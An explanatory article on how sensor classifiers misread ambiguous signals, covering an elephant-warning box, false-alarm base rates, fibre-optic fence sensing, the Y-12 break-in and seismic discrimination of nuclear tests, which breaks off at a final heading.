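# How Machines Interpret Ambiguous Sensor Data, and How They Misread a Situation

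## How a machine turns sensor readings into a judgment

Sensor-based classification uses instruments and software to sort physical events into categories. An instrument measures something simple, such as the shaking of the ground, the pressure in a buried tube or the strength of a radio echo, and a program gives the measurement a label such as "intrusion", "explosion" or "incoming missile". Security companies put these systems on fences. Seismologists use them to tell earthquakes from bomb tests, armed forces to identify aircraft, and carmakers to detect people on the road ahead. The label often goes to someone who cannot see the event and has little time to act.

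Engineers call the program or rule that sorts readings into categories a classifier. It uses only the reading, and the same reading usually fits several causes. For example, a burglar's step and a branch falling nearby both move a little soil. The classifier can therefore choose the wrong category even when all the equipment works as intended.

### From the ground to the alarm panel

A warning device for villages in southern India is a good example because its designers published nearly every step of how it works. *ZoionNET* (Vijay, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a battery-powered box with about $134 in parts. The designers tested it at the forest edge in the Melagiri hills, where elephants trample crops and occasionally kill farmers.

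Suppose an elephant walks past and its footsteps shake the ground. A $4 vibration switch inside the box senses the shaking. A small circuit turns the switch's chatter into a clean on-or-off voltage, which a microcontroller digitizes by sampling it about every tenth of a millisecond. The controller counts the "on" samples in each second. This count is a feature, meaning a quantity computed from the raw signal that the classifier uses to make its decision. The controller then rescales the count to a score between 0 and 1023, which reaches its maximum at a count of 150. It compares the score with thresholds, the scores at which the system assigns a category or raises an alarm. A score of 600 or more gives "elephant" and a score from 250 to 599 gives "cheetah". In either case the box texts forest rangers, who decide what to do. One alert shown in the paper has a score of 968.

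A score of 600 corresponds to a count of about 88. At a tenth of a millisecond per sample, that is roughly nine milliseconds of shaking, which is not unique to elephants. A cow rubbing against the post could presumably hold the switch on for as long. Vijay and colleagues acknowledge that they have never evaluated the vibration rule, and they collected no figures on false alerts.

The box also has a microphone, and the path from sound to category is longer but has the same joints. The software cuts the sound into overlapping windows of a fifth of a second and converts each into a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. A small neural network scores the picture for the presence of any target animal. A larger network, which names the species, runs only after the small one has given high scores for a while. The rule for "a while" is a running average:

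new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × old average

If α is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, one stray score of 1 lifts an average of zero only to 0.2, and it takes five such scores in a row to cross the threshold. The smoothing absorbs isolated errors, but it adds some delay and may miss a short call. This method also differs from the vibration channel in where its features come from. An engineer chose the count of "on" samples for the vibration channel, whereas the networks acquired their features through thousands of small adjustments during training, and nobody wrote those features down.

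### Why different causes look alike

Most security sensors establish what is normal and signal when a change exceeds a preset threshold, according to the *Perimeter Security Sensor Technologies Handbook* (1998), a US government guide for people who guard bases and prisons. They differ in what they measure. A geophone, buried a few inches down, converts ground vibration into a voltage. A buried pressure sensor compares the pressure in two liquid-filled tubes about four feet apart as a weight passes over. Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echo to get distance. The strength of the echo gives a rough idea of size, and the shift in its frequency gives speed toward or away from the antenna.

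Sensors reduce an event to a few numbers, which don't identify its cause. A runner presses harder on the soil than a walker, and a heavy person harder than a light one, so a light runner and a heavy walker can produce the same pressure. Trees, fences and lamp posts rock in the wind and pass the movement into the ground. Even a geophone that works correctly picks up this movement, so the *Handbook* calls for placing geophones at least 30 feet from any tree.

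A well-chosen feature can separate causes that look alike on another feature. *CSI Phase Averaging for High-Sensitivity Wi-Fi Sensing in Low-Multipath Environments* (2026) examines how to tell crows on a blueberry bush from leaves in the wind, using disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. Leaves cannot move faster than the wind that pushes them. Over five hours of one July morning, the wind stayed at or below 3.4 metres per second 99.5% of the time, so with a speed threshold of 3.5 metres per second, wind would cause a false alarm less than 0.5% of the time. The margin is thin, because crows that hopped up from the ground also moved at about 3.5 metres per second. The same threshold would also have a different error rate on a gustier day.

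### Four places where error enters

Sometimes a sensor does not record the information the classifier needs, and better software cannot recover it. Loose soil muffles footsteps before they reach a geophone. The Melagiri box is designed to detect trumpeting and similar calls and does not cover the rumbles below 30 hertz, which carry much farther. Its microphone picks up almost nothing from an elephant walking quietly.

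**The set of categories.** A classifier can only output the categories its designers gave it. The Melagiri forest has wild boar and gaur, a large wild ox, and both raid crops, but the box has no category for either. If a gaur shakes the switch hard enough, the box reports an elephant. The big cat in the area is the leopard, but the box reports "cheetah" because its designers trained that category on cheetah recordings. One remedy is to add a category for uncertain readings. The gas-leak sensor in *Ultralow-power standoff acoustic leak detection* (2025) sorts each listening period into "quiet", "leak" or "noise", where "noise" means that the surroundings are too loud for a reliable answer.

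An **assignment** error occurs when the program picks the wrong category even though the right one exists and the signal is decent. Cheetah chirps sound rather like birds, and Vijay and colleagues had to add bird recordings because their detection network confused the two. Their two networks reached accuracies of 97.4% and 94.6%, but the test clips came from the same public sources as the training data, mainly YouTube and Freesound. A forest has different background noise and recording distances. Such a difference between the data a classifier was built on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. The designers expect it to lower accuracy but have not measured by how much.

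The problem is harder with aircraft. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, built a classifier that sorts simulated radar targets into eight types by speed, height, acceleration, turn rate and echo strength. In their simulation, bombers and airliners have the same range of speeds, 75 to 105 metres per second, and the same turn rates, so they added a joint category, "bomber or airliner", for cases where the evidence does not separate the two. Accuracy rose to 88%, from 85% with a standard method of combining evidence, and the number of misclassified bomber segments fell from 475 to 251. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, which counts the joint answer as correct for either aircraft, but the joint answer still reflects the uncertainty in the evidence better than a confident "airliner" would.

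A radar system can show that an aircraft is approaching without showing whether it intends to attack. The system keeps a track of each object, which is a running record of its position, speed, height and assigned identity, but not its purpose. *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* (Steinberg, 2006) treats a threat as a product of capability, opportunity and intent. Radar gives some evidence of capability, through the type of aircraft, and of opportunity, through its range. Intent has to be determined from another source or guessed from what such movements usually mean.

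The guess is easy to overlook once a program prints it as an output. Bhutia and colleagues report 93% accuracy in predicting whether a target is hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. But they define a target as "attacking" if it is getting closer and its nose points at the observer, and they combine this with the type of aircraft to produce the answers they score the program against. The 93% therefore measures how often the program agrees with their own rules on simulated flights, not how well it identifies a pilot's purpose. An airliner whose route happens to lead toward the observer is labelled "suspicious". A target identified only as "bomber or airliner" on the same course meets the written definitions of both "suspicious" and "hostile".

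*Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition* (2023) defines intent as the probability that a protected area is the target's destination. This estimate is useful to an operator who sees two drones and has time to respond to only one, but it does not distinguish a lost hobbyist from an attacker with the same destination.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a classifier that rarely errs can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm when the threat is rare. The threat's base rate is how often it occurs, regardless of the sensor readings.

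Suppose a fence sensor classifies its signal in ten-second windows, 8,640 a day, and one window every 100 days contains an intruder. The sensor raises an alarm in 99% of windows with an intruder (its hit rate) and misses the other 1%. It also raises an alarm in 0.1% of windows without an intruder (its false alarm rate). Many of these will be nuisance alarms, which are false alarms caused by real but harmless events such as wind or animals. The *Handbook* combines nuisance alarms and unexplained ones in a single rate because a guard can seldom tell the cause at once and has to respond to all of them.

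Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm means an intruder:

P(intruder given alarm) = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

In 100 days there are 864,000 windows, one of which contains an intruder. That window produces 0.99 correct alarms on average, and the other 863,999 produce about 864 false ones. So 0.99 of every 864.99 alarms are correct, or about 0.11%.

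People who hear "99% hit rate, 0.1% false alarms" tend to expect nearly all alarms to be real. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012), which makes the same argument about searches for alien radio signals, attributes this mistake to confusing the share of harmless windows that trigger the sensor, here 0.1%, with the share of alarms that are false, here 99.89%.

A sensor that never missed would raise the figure only from 0.11% to 0.12%, while cutting the false alarm rate to one in a million would raise it to 53%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same asymmetry in software that scans computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log entries a day and two intrusions that affect ten entries each. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of alarms would be real. At one in 1,000,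 the share drops to about 2%. Progress since then has been slow, at least in that field. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had around one false alarm per hundred harmless events.

A classifier's score can also mislead, if read as a probability, when threats are rarer in use than they were in training. Engineers often train on equal numbers of threats and non-threats because real threats are scarce. Suppose such a classifier gives a window a score of 0.99, and that this is the correct probability for the balanced training data. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for converting such a probability to a new base rate, provided that nothing else about the data has changed. At the fence, where one window in 864,000 contains an intruder, the probability falls from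 99% to about 0.01%.

### What a second sensor adds

One way to reduce false alarms is to add a second sensor and raise the alarm only when both detect an intruder. This is a simple form of sensor fusion, which combines several readings into one judgment. If the second sensor has the same hit and false-alarm rates as the first, and their errors are independent, both detect an intruder with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, compared with 99% for one sensor. Both raise a false alarm in the same window with probability one in a million, which leaves 0.86 false alarms per 100 days. A double alarm is therefore correct about 53% of the time, nearly 500 times as often as an alarm from a single sensor.

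All of this rests on the word "independent". Wind that shakes one sensor shakes its neighbour too. What counts is how often the second sensor also raises an alarm in the windows where the first has already raised a false one:

| Second sensor also alarms in this share of the first sensor's false alarms | False double alarms per intruder | Chance that a double alarm is an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 0.86 | 53% |
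| 1% | 8.6 | 10% |
| 10% | 86 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 432 | 0.23% |

If half of the false alarms have a shared cause, the second sensor merely doubles the original 0.11%.

Sensors often respond to the same cause. In *Distributed Multimodal Monitoring and Prediction for PV Asset and Site Conditions* (2026), readings from vibration sensors on solar panels accounted for about 74% of the variation in local wind speed, and sensors on the same rack showed some of the same resonance frequencies. In effect, they were all measuring the wind. Using different kinds of sensor helps less than one might hope, because the *Handbook* names wind as a source of trouble for geophones, buried optical fibre, buried pressure tubes and helicopter listening posts. The Department of Energy's *Complementary Intrusion Detection Sensors* defines a good pairing as one in which each sensor makes up for what the other lacks in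 detection, nuisance alarms or resistance to tampering. A buried geophone and a radar might qualify in a high wind, if there are no moving branches in the radar's view.

A program that multiplies the evidence from each sensor as though the errors were independent will print 53% in both calm and storm, so its output hides any dependence between them. Elkan notes that classifiers that assume this kind of independence usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although they often still rank cases in the right order.

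### How sure is sure enough

A probability of 0.11% sounds like a reason to stay indoors. Whether it is depends on what the two possible mistakes cost.

Let p be the probability of a threat, given all the evidence. Write C_FA for the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_miss for the cost of failing to act on a real threat, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

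(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

and rearranging gives the rule: act when

p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss)

Elkan derives a general version and concludes from it that it can be right to act as if something were true when it probably is not. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. He also warns against measuring the costs from different baselines. A guard's trip costs the same whether or not anyone is at the fence, so C_miss should be the loss from staying in when someone is there, minus the cost of the trip.

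Suppose that a needless trip to the fence costs $50, and that an unchallenged intruder costs $100,000 more than one met by a guard. The guard should then go whenever the probability of an intruder exceeds 50 ÷ 100,050, or 0.05%. For the lone alarm, that probability is 0.11%, so the guard should go, even though the trip will almost certainly be needless.

That holds as long as the guard keeps checking properly. *Introduction to Interior and Exterior Sensors* (Bishop, 2008), a training course from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the probability that the sensor responds by the probability that somebody assesses the alarm correctly. About 865 trips per intruder cost some $43,000. If the empty trips wear the guards down so that they check properly only four times in ten, the expected saving falls to just under $40,000, which is less than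 the trips cost. Axelsson, drawing on studies of power stations and paper mills, thought that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false, well before false alarms outnumbered true ones by 800 to one.

If the action is instead to fire at whatever is by the fence, the evidence is the same, but C_FA is now the death of a child or a lost walker. If the people responsible judge that to be a hundred times worse than letting an intruder through, the threshold is 100 ÷ 101, about 99%. The single alarm falls far short of that, and so does the double alarm at 53%. Someone who judged the two mistakes equally bad would get a threshold of 50%, and the double alarm would then justify firing. People, not sensors, decide how bad each mistake is, sometimes without noticing, when they choose a number such as 600.

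The rule compares only two actions, but often a third is possible, which is to look again. Sending a guard is partly a way to get a better estimate of p, whereas firing a shot ends the inquiry. Waiting also carries a risk, which rises quickly when an aircraft is a few minutes away.

### Three things called an explanation

When an alarm leads to harm, people ask for an explanation, and they may mean any of three things.

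Investigators may want a record of what the system did. The Melagiri alert is a brief record that gives the score, 968, the category, "elephant", and the text "Vibration threshold exceeded, data of an elephant sent." Together with a time and a list of recipients, this would let them reconstruct the sequence of events. But the wording goes beyond the evidence, because the switch registered only shaking, which the rule classified as an elephant.

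They may want to know why the system produced that output. For the vibration channel, the full explanation is that 968 is at least 600. Anyone can test this by entering 599, which produces "cheetah". The sound channel has no such threshold, because its output depends on a great many learned numbers at once. Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed, but a score is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the decision.

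Or they may want a justification for the decision someone made. That requires the probability that an elephant was there, given a score of 968 and the number of elephants in the area, and the consequences of going out and of staying in. It also requires a reason for setting the threshold at 600, and Vijay and colleagues have no evaluation that would provide one. Even a perfect record and an exact account of the output would not provide any of this.

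Whether an action is justified also depends on what people knew when they acted. If an alarm has a 0.11% chance of being real, a guard who walks out to check the fence has made no mistake even if nobody is there, but an officer who fires on the same alarm has made one even if the shot happens to hit a real intruder.

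## Vibration sensors on fences

An optical fibre, the same kind of glass thread that carries internet traffic, can monitor many kilometres of fence with no electronics along the way. Installers tie it to the fence or bury it alongside. Equipment at one end sends laser light into the fibre and measures what comes back. Shaking the fence stretches the fibre very slightly, which changes the returning light.

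### How light registers a movement

Glass contains microscopic irregularities that scatter a little light back toward the laser. In distributed acoustic sensing, the equipment sends short pulses down the fibre and times this backscatter. The light has to travel out and back, so

distance = c × t ÷ (2n)

where c is the speed of light in a vacuum, t is the delay, and n is the factor by which glass slows light, about 1.46. A delay of one microsecond corresponds to about 103 metres of fibre.

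The delay in the returning light gives the position of a disturbance. The size of the disturbance comes from the light's phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle of peaks and troughs. Duan, Chen and He (2025), in *A cross-modal pre-training framework with video data for improving performance and generalization*, give a formula by which stretching the fibre by 110 nanometres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair, shifts the phase by one radian, or about a sixth of a cycle. With thousands of pulses a second, a single cable acts as a long row of separate vibration sensors.

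Other systems rely on interference between two beams. A Michelson interferometer splits the laser light between two fibres with mirrors at their far ends and combines the reflections. In a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, the two halves of the light travel in the same direction along separate fibres and meet at the far end. If the fence moves one fibre more than the other, the waves get out of step. The brightness where they meet is

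I = I₁ + I₂ + 2√(I₁I₂) × cos Δφ

where I₁ and I₂ are the brightnesses of the two beams and Δφ is the phase difference between them. Two beams of brightness 1 give 4 when they are in step and 0 when they are half a cycle apart. A simple interferometer produces one signal for the whole cable, so it records a vibration in detail but is poor at locating it. Backscatter locates the vibration well, but the returning light can fade at some points along the fibre.

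### From a climb to a label

*DUPLE* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each step for cables that use a Michelson interferometer. When someone starts to climb a mesh fence, their hands and feet jerk the wire, which moves the cable. The equipment samples the phase of the light 50,000 times a second, and the software processes about three seconds at a time, or 150,000 samples.

The software cuts these into overlapping slices, here about 20 milliseconds long, and turns them into a spectrogram, a picture of frequency against time, much as the Melagiri box does with sound. A sharp blow appears as a streak across many frequencies at one moment. Falling water gives a dense, continuous texture. *An Attention-Enhanced Φ-OTDR Event Recognition Framework for Edge-Based Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (Lan, Li and Teng, 2025) reports this texture in recordings from another fibre.

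A neural network then reduces the picture from 513 rows and 294 columns to 128 numbers, called features. Training adjusts the network's settings until recordings of the same kind of event get similar numbers. A second network does the same with the raw waveform.

DUPLE, the name of both the method and the paper, labels a new recording by comparing it with a few recordings from the same fence whose causes people have already noted. It groups these into up to three typical patterns per category, since one climb can differ a good deal from another, and scores each category by how closely the new recording matches its patterns. Another small network sets the weights of the picture and the waveform, using 26 simple statistics such as the signal's energy and dominant frequency. The category with the highest score becomes the label, in this case "climbing".

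The label means only that the vibration is more like earlier recordings of climbing than recordings of the other categories. Finding which parts of the picture produced the resemblance requires a separate attribution method.

### The same climb at another fence

The fibre records the movement of whatever holds it, so a recording depends on the fence as well as the climber. He and colleagues plotted signals from climbs on wire mesh, barbed wire, a wall and a type of netting, and found differences in strength, frequency mix and pulse shape. Mesh is light and springy, so a foothold probably rattles the whole panel. A wall barely moves, so the cable probably picks up little more than a series of knocks. The signal also depends on how far the climber is from the cable and how firmly the cable is attached.

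Conditions can vary even along one cable. Duan and colleagues recorded traffic with a roadside fibre and got stronger signals from roughly the first 160 metres, where the cable had better contact with the ground. Background noise also varies. *Semi-Supervised Learned Autoencoder for Classification of Events in Distributed Fibre Acoustic Sensors* (2025) describes a commercial system that detects footsteps from vibrations between 20 and 40 hertz. Near highways, traffic often fills that band, so the system also uses a narrower band from 35 to 40 hertz.

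These differences between sites are a form of distribution shift, and He and colleagues measured its effect on two benchmarks. Their recordings came from a Chinese company in which one of them holds shares. The first benchmark has 707 recordings from one barbed wire and one wire mesh installation, labeled as background, climbing, rain or smashing. The second has 1,593 recordings from a net, a concrete wall and a railing, labeled as background, ladder climbing or impact.

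In each test, they trained the classifiers on every installation in the benchmark except one, then tested them on that one. A classifier trained only on barbed wire, for example, had to label events on mesh. The table gives average accuracies.

| Method | Labelled recordings from the new site | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 25% | 33% |
| Seven ordinary classifiers | none | 22–42% | 54–69% |
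| GroupDRO, a training method meant to cope with differences between sites | none | 58% | 72% |
| Best earlier method that uses local recordings | five per category | 50% | 66% |
| DUPLE | five per category | 63% | 77% |

On the first benchmark, always choosing the new site's most common category would have averaged 36% accuracy, and five of the seven ordinary classifiers did worse. One neural network recognized none of the climbs. On the second benchmark, accuracy varied widely between sites. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, averaged 57% across three sites, with a standard deviation of 48 points, so it must have been wrong more than nine times in ten at one site.

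DUPLE had the best average on both benchmarks, partly because it used labeled recordings from the new fence. Someone has to climb and hit that fence and label the recordings before the method can work there. The ordinary classifiers and GroupDRO did not use such recordings, yet GroupDRO came within six points of DUPLE on both benchmarks. With one local recording per category, DUPLE scored 59% and 68%, and ten recordings per category were no better than five.

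DUPLE's performance also varied by site. He and colleagues report an F1 score for each installation, which falls when a classifier misses events in a category or wrongly assigns other events to it. DUPLE scored 95% on the net and 82% on the railing, but only 52% on the concrete wall, where GroupDRO and an older method, ProtoNet, did slightly better. He and colleagues call DUPLE's lead statistically significant based on 1,000 random draws of test recordings. But every draw came from the same few sites, so the calculation cannot show how well DUPLE would work on another fence.

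On the first benchmark, DUPLE labelled 65% of climbs correctly. A climb mislabelled as "rain" would presumably raise no alarm.

### What accuracy conceals

He and colleagues report low accuracy at new sites but not how accurate the same classifiers are at the fences they were trained on, so their tables do not show how far accuracy falls. Studies that train and test on the same installations give a rough idea of accuracy at a familiar site. On the same public dataset of fibre recordings, Lan and colleagues reached 99.94% and Duan and colleagues reached 99.9%. *Phase-OTDR Event Detection Using Image-Based Data Transformation and Deep Learning* (2025) reports about 99%, also on public data. Tomasov, Zaviska and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Perimeter Security*, got 85.6% on events such as passing vehicles, construction work and people tampering with a fence. The studies use different categories,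 so the gap between these figures and DUPLE's 63% and 77% is only a rough measure of how much accuracy falls at a new site.

Duan and colleagues also tested their network on a trench in Zhengzhou, where it had to identify machines such as excavators and road rollers. Its error rate rose from 0.1% to 4.7%, even though they had retrained it on about 1,100 recordings from the trench. When they used only 280 of these recordings, the error rate was 9.1%. A network of the same design trained only on the trench recordings had an error rate of 19.1% with the full set and 34.8% with the smaller one.

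Accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a system works as an alarm. *Sagnac-Assisted Enhanced φ-OTDR for Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers on recordings from a 10-kilometre fibre in six categories: background, digging, knocking, water flow, fence shaking and walking. It treats every category except background as a threat. The nuisance alarm rate is the share of background recordings that a classifier labels as a threat, and the miss rate is the share of threat recordings that it labels as background.

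| Classifier | Accuracy | Nuisance alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen frequency features | 41% | 36% | 22% |
| Hand-chosen measures of irregularity | 44% | 48% | 11% |
| Combined hand-chosen features | 56% | 33% | 3% |
| Neural network, single branch | 86% | 13% | 0% |
| Neural network, two branches | 90% | 5% | 0% |

The two-branch network mislabelled one recording in ten but missed no threats. Most of its errors confused one threat with another, such as knocking with shaking, which raises an alarm either way. Such an error lowers accuracy as much as a missed intruder does. The second row of the table shows slightly higher accuracy than the first and half the miss rate, but more nuisance alarms.

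In preliminary trials, Wang and colleagues tried 24 ways of dividing the signals from 12 points on the fibre between the two branches of the network. One version was only 76% accurate but had no nuisance alarms and no misses, so it was a better alarm than the final network, which was 90% accurate. Another version also had no nuisance alarms, but it missed 44.5% of threats.

These rates come from small numbers of recordings. Wang and colleagues list 589 background recordings in their test set, but no whole number out of 589 gives 5.00%. All the rates in their main comparison are consistent with a test on 80 background recordings and 400 threats, where 5% would be four false alarms. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%, and the difference between the 90% network and the 76% one could be due to chance.

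The phrase "10-kilometre fibre" also suggests a longer fence than the one in the recordings. Wang and colleagues probably used BJTUSensor's *Phi-OTDR_dataset_and_codes* (2022), the public dataset from Beijing Jiaotong University that Lan and Duan used, because the number of recordings in every category is the same. Ten members of the university's team staged the recorded events on 50-metre stretches at the ends of a 5-kilometre and a 10-kilometre fibre. The 10 kilometres are mostly the distance the light travels to reach the test area.

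BJTUSensor defines the nuisance alarm rate differently, as the share of alarms that are false. By that definition, four false alarms among 404 is a rate of 1%. The rate is so low because the test has five threats for every background recording. At a real fence nearly every recording is background, so by the base-rate calculation nearly every alarm would be false. Each recording from the longer fibre lasts 1.25 seconds, which makes 69,120 recordings a day. If 5% of them set off false alarms, a stretch of some 120 metres would produce about 3,500 false alarms a day. A working system would presumably wait for several detections in a row and raise fewer. Wang and colleagues planned a test with realistic proportions of background, but they report no figures from it and say only that they expected the two-branch network to do best.

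Recordings from working sites show a similar problem with misses. *Semi-Supervised Learned Autoencoder for Classification of Events in Distributed Fibre Acoustic Sensors* describes a footstep system from T8, a Russian manufacturer whose staff helped write the paper, and uses recordings from seven perimeters in operation. The classifier was 97% accurate, but only a fifth of the test recordings contained footsteps, so a program that never reported any would have been 80% accurate. The classifier missed 395 of 3,860 recordings of footsteps, about one in ten.

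### When a correct label is not enough

The "impact" category in He and colleagues' second benchmark includes blows from tools, rocks and wildlife, so "impact" is the correct label both for a burglar hitting the railing with a hammer and for a deer running into it. Even if a system scored perfectly on this benchmark, a guard could not tell from that label whether someone was attacking the fence.

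Wang and colleagues' "threats" include flowing water and anyone on foot, so a guard on patrol counts as a threat. The T8 recordings have the opposite problem, because they count digging by hand as "noise". Digging originally had its own category, but the test was only about footsteps, so its designers merged it with noise, which already included passing vehicles and excavation by heavy machinery. The classifier is therefore scored as correct when it labels a person digging under the fence as noise.

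With finer categories and enough recordings of deer, a classifier might learn to distinguish deer from hammer blows. But a maintenance worker and an intruder who use the same hammer on the same fence make the same vibration. To tell them apart, someone has to look, or at least check whether any work is scheduled that night.

### When most alarms are false

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee stores most of the US stock of highly enriched uranium. In July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke through its fence and reached the uranium building. Alarms sounded, but the guards ignored them because false alarms were routine and the cameras covering the area were broken, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The protesters sang and chanted slogans until a single guard arrived 20 minutes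 later.

The Department of Energy is responsible for the site, and its inspector general's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found "troubling displays of ineptitude in responding to alarms" and failures to maintain critical equipment. POGO's *Break-In Reveals "Ineptitude" at Nuke Facility, Probe Finds* gives details from the inquiry. One guard turned off an alarm without looking for its cause. Others heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance workers, who sometimes came after dark without warning. The camera facing the break-in had been broken for about six months.

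On most nights the guards' assumptions would probably have been right, and routine false alarms had given them every reason to lose faith in the system, as Axelsson expected. But at a uranium store, a missed intrusion could do far more harm than an unnecessary walk to the fence. The inspector general concluded that the officers' actions did not match the seriousness of the situation or follow the site's own protocols.

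He also criticized management, and the broken camera shows why. An operator with a working camera can check an alarm in seconds, but without one, someone has to make a trip for each alarm, which becomes less realistic as false alarms increase. The sensors at Y-12 responded, but by the Sandia course's calculation their response had no value once the guard switched off the alarm without assessing it.

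Oak Ridge Today reported that the site then took steps to reduce false alarms and overhauled its security systems. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) found that Argus, the site's new alarm system, was not fully compatible with the old wiring cabinets and sensors, which had significantly increased the number of false and nuisance alarms. Operators told the auditors that constantly dealing with nuisance alarms kept them from doing their jobs efficiently. The maps on their screens were also cluttered with unnecessary features such as parking lots, which slowed their response, and some places had different names from those in the old system.

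A later audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General found that Hanford, another of the department's nuclear sites, could improve how it collected and analysed data on false and nuisance alarms. Without good data, managers cannot tell how often a sensor gives false alarms, or whether new software has made the problem better or worse.

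## Earthquake or explosion

When a station records a short burst of shaking from hundreds of kilometres away, seismologists have to decide whether it came from an earthquake, a quarry blast or a nuclear test. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, so a state that carried one out would have good reason to disguise it.

### What a blast and a slipping fault send out

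An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, sending out compressional waves, or P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path. In an earthquake, the two sides of a fault slide past each other, which produces P waves and also strong shear waves, or S waves, which shake the rock from side to side. P waves arrive first because they travel faster. The seismologist Dengler (2026) writes in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* that she used to put a recording of an earthquake and one of an explosion on the final exam of her introductory course, and most students could tell which was the explosion.

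Seismologists turn the difference into a feature:

P/S ratio = strength of the P waves ÷ strength of the S waves

A high ratio of P waves to S waves suggests an explosion, because explosions produce only weak S waves. For large events, seismologists can use stations thousands of kilometres away and compare a magnitude based on P waves with one based on surface waves, which are also weak in explosions. Only closer stations record small events, and *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks using the P/S* (2017), a study of North Korea's tests, explains that the uneven crust makes the strength of both kinds of wave fluctuate much more at short range. For small events, seismologists instead compare P and S waves at particular frequencies. Around former test sites, this has worked about as well as the magnitude comparison does for large events.

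Depth can also rule out an explosion. Nobody drills tens of kilometres down to test a bomb, so an event at that depth is an earthquake.

### Why small blasts are harder to identify

Background noise pulls the P/S ratio toward 1. Suppose an explosion produces P waves of strength 8 and S waves of strength 1, an earthquake produces P waves of strength 1 and S waves of strength 4, and the noise at the station has a strength of 0.1. The noise barely affects the ratios, which are about 8 for the explosion and 0.25 for the earthquake. If both events were 20 times weaker, the explosion's S waves would have a strength of 0.05, and the station would measure mostly noise where the S waves should be. The measured strength is the square root of the sum of the squares of the signal and the noise, so the ratios would be about 3.7 for the explosion and 0.5 for the earthquake. The explosion's ratio would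 fall from 32 times the earthquake's to about seven times.

Relying on a single station adds another difficulty, because a fault sends out stronger waves in some directions than in others. In the plane in which the fault slips, P waves are strongest at 45 degrees to the fault, and S waves in that direction are theoretically zero. Scattering in real rock fills in some of the missing S waves, but a station in that direction can still record an earthquake that looks rather like an explosion. Stations in other directions would expose the mistake. The Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?* (2024), which has "99% detectable" in its headline, describes a method that uses the whole pattern of rock deformation at the source. Working out that pattern normally requires good recordings from several directions, which small events rarely provide.

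Explosion-like sources can also produce S waves. A meteorite strike should make mostly P waves, so researchers had proposed using the ratio between P and S waves to find impacts among the quakes recorded by InSight, a NASA lander on Mars. But *Discrimination of Tectonic, Swarm and Impact-related Marsquakes using Spectral Characteristics* (2026) reports surprisingly strong S waves from known small impacts near the lander. Some P waves may turn into S waves close to the source, or an impact at an angle may push the ground sideways. The ratio alone could not identify an impact with certainty.

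A government can also deliberately weaken the signal by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Much of the energy then heats and compresses the air instead of pushing directly on the rock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 National Academies report that puts the largest recorded reduction at a factor of 70, in salt, and the expected reduction in other rock at a factor of 20 to 40. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, puts the reduction at a factor of about 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities. He estimates that a cavity 20 metres in radius could hide a nuclear explosion equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT from seismic stations, though in hard rock radioactive gas might escape through cracks and reveal it.

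There are few decoupled explosions to learn from. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the explosives were set off in a tunnel to mimic a decoupled test.

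An earthquake at the right moment can hide a blast too. The US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that this could not work effectively. Carmichael and his colleagues at Los Alamos tested that conclusion in *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes* (2025), using detectors that search for the waveforms of known explosions. They scaled down recordings of explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones, then added them to recordings of earthquakes. In ordinary noise the detectors found a 1.7-ton blast 97% of the time, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025). When an earthquake occurred within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres of the blast, the detection rate fell to 37%.

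According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025), an earthquake could hide an explosion only if the blast were small enough that just one array (a cluster of linked sensors) could detect it, and if no radioactive material leaked out. The experiment tested only whether the blast could be detected. Someone who found it among the earthquake's waves would still have to work out what it was.

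### A classifier for the Pacific Northwest

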